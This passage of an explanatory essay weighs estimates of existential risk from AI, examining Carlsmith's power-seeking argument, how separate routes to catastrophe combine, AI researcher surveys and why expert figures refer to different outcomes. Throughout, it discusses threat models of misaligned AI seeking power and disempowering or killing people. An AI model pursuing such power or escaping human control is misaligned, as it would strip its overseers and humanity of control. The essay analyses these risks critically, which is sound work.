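Carlsmith's total is very unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for every claim, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood. A long chain of claims can also make an estimate artificially low, because people hesitate to give any claim more than about 90%. Ten claims at 90% multiply to 35%, and twenty to 12%. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing his six claims into three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak reassurance, because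 he already knew the result of the six-claim version when he chose the new numbers.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a related complaint, that asking what must go wrong, rather than what must go right, may bias readers towards low estimates. If disaster requires five things that are each 80% likely, it happens 33% of the time. If safety requires five such things, disaster happens 67% of the time. Soares similarly says that it may be more natural to treat the ways things could go wrong as alternatives than as joint requirements.

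Carlsmith partly agrees, and calls his estimate a lower bound even for power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second claim. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### Why routes don't simply add up

Carlsmith's 5% covers only misaligned power-seeking. He left out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and those in which misaligned AI causes a catastrophe without seeking power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise treats misaligned power-seeking as one class of danger, alongside misuse and harmful interactions among many systems. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) model AI takeover and warn that accidents and deliberate misuse would make the total risk greater. Narrow definitions can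 mislead because, as a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* points out, an author can lower an estimate just by moving some of the risk into another category.

For two routes A and B, the total is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If an AI takeover and an AI-assisted coup each have a 5% chance and can't both happen, the chance of at least one is 10%. If they are independent, it is 9.75%. If one never happens without the other, it is 5%. A second route to catastrophe can therefore raise the overall probability by anything from zero to that route's own probability.

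AI scenarios probably overlap a good deal, because many of them depend on the same failures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments prove unable to regulate AI. If they fail, each of three routes has an independent 25% chance of happening, and if they succeed, none can happen. Each route then has a 5% chance overall, which suggests a total of 15%, but the true figure is

0.2 × (1 − 0.75³) ≈ 11.6%.

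The overlap has a useful side. Halving the chance that governments fail would halve the risk from all three routes at once.

For the 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Even assuming practical countermeasures, they gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. These chances can't be added to give a total above 50%, because one disaster could fall under several of these headings. The ratings support only a total above 10%. They are also hard to compare with Carlsmith's figures, because a catastrophe of inequality and unemployment is unlikely to mean extinction.

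### Can critics hit a moving target?

Having several routes to catastrophe also lets people who fear AI switch scenarios when one is challenged. If a critic shows that no machine could be omnipotent, they can turn to coups, and if the critic explains how governments could prevent coups, they can turn to gradual disempowerment. Carlsmith mentions that the researchers Tom Adamczewski, Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo suggested the arguments had drifted over the years, though Ngo's views later changed. Carlsmith saw some drift himself, but he replies that the central idea has stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad they might have reason to disempower people. Unlike some writers, he doesn't treat a sudden leap in AI ability as essential to this argument.

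That defends one argument, but the critics object to the whole collection. Researchers are dodging this objection if their total estimate doesn't fall when one of their scenarios is refuted. Suppose a researcher gives 6% to takeovers, 3% to coups and 3% to gradual disempowerment, with no overlap, for a total of 12%. If a critic proves that takeovers are impossible, the total should fall to about 6%. A researcher who still says 12% didn't get that number from the scenarios. Carlsmith does well on this test, because he says he would feel much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of his claims were false.

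Grace makes the arguments more concrete by describing, for each gap she sees in the case for AI risk, what the world might look like if the gap mattered. In one of these worlds, customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, as an image generator does, and companies easily avoid building anything that pursues goals. Companies have deployed agents on a huge scale since she wrote that in 2022, so this reassurance looks weaker now.

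Critics also object that the probabilities aren't measurements. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. They argue that we can judge how plausible such futures are but can't prove or disprove them.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly" and notes that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he talks to about AI risk already worry about it. He still prefers a number to a phrase like "significant risk", because it lets people see where they disagree. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the research group that Grace leads, adds that governments can't avoid guessing, since any decision to rush or regulate a technology is a bet on its effects. These arguments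 justify making estimates without showing that the estimates are accurate.

The critics' strongest point is that the scenarios depend heavily on hidden assumptions about society. Bareis and his co-authors found that the papers they reviewed rarely discuss infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They searched in September 2024 and included only peer-reviewed work, so they missed the main accounts of AI-assisted coups and gradual disempowerment, which appeared in 2025 and discuss institutions far more. But those accounts also depend on claims about how institutions behave, such as that rivals can't make a deal or that officials will keep delegating.

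Carlsmith's fourth claim is a good example. He expects smaller incidents to warn people first, so his 65% assumes that they respond inadequately. He is pessimistic about international cooperation, citing climate change, and expects careless developers to put pressure on careful ones. Knowing how neural networks work helps little in judging any of this. A political scientist who expected governments to respond well and put the claim at 20% would get a total of 1.6%. At least Carlsmith states the assumption and gives it a number, which makes it easy to challenge.

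### Which outcome do the experts have in mind?

Ball complains that journalists rarely ask where the experts' figures come from, and he thinks the real argument is about framing rather than probabilities. Even people who disagree with him about framing should ask what each figure refers to.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the largest of AI Impacts' surveys, held in 2023. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the next survey, from 2024, over half of the respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

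One version of the 2023 question asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or disempower it equally permanently and severely. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% when asked a slightly altered version before the event began. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are likely to be more worried than most, though the change in wording and two years of progress in AI may also have raised the figure.

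Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey, so worried people might have been overrepresented. AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of very advanced AI. This makes it unlikely that campaigners produced the result, but it also means many of the answers came from people with no considered view.

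Wording greatly affected the answers elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is a reason to distrust these respondents' precise forecasts.

The extinction questions also didn't specify "by which mechanism" extinction would happen, as Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace answers that it is still worth knowing whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern. Both are right, because the survey is good evidence that concern is widespread in the field but doesn't show whether respondents were imagining an escaped superintelligence,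 a war or a slow loss of influence.

Individual experts differ far more than the survey medians suggest. Grey and Segerie list estimates of doom from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and note that people use "doom" for different outcomes. The public warnings of September 2026 also described different outcomes. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, spoke of AI killing everyone. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered current risks low and was looking ten years ahead.

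| Who | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5%, raised to over 10% in 2022 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, by any route and at any time |
| Christiano, September 2026 | "Meaningful risk", without a number | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term |
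| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Alexander, as Pinker reports in November 2026 | Between one in five and one in three | Human extinction by AI |

Hubinger's figure is similar to Carlsmith's later one but much more alarming. Spread evenly, Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while Carlsmith's 10% over the 48 years from 2022 to 2070 is about 0.2% a year. Hubinger's figure is also for extinction, which is worse than the disempowerment Carlsmith considers. Christiano's warning could come true with everyone still alive.

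Growiec and Prettner calculate that a benevolent planner would give up a great deal to avoid extinction by AI, even if the risk were low. If nobody could remove the risk, the planner might prefer not to build such AI at all, though this result can reverse if people's benefit from ever greater wealth has no upper limit. These conclusions don't depend on malice or omnipotence, but they do depend on the probability of extinction being more than negligible, which LeCun denies.

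In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong look for the source of such disagreements in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They used AI models to compare thousands of pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk and find the root of each conflict. About 40% of the conflicts came from claims about cause and effect, 26% from forecasts, 19% from present facts and 11% from values. The podcast's guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the study didn't judge who was right.

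LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with countermeasures spreading alongside it, much as spam filters followed spam. Yampolskiy thinks that AI systems will keep changing themselves and that an existential failure allows no second chance. Evidence could narrow their disagreements about how fast AI will gain power and whether people could recover from its failures.
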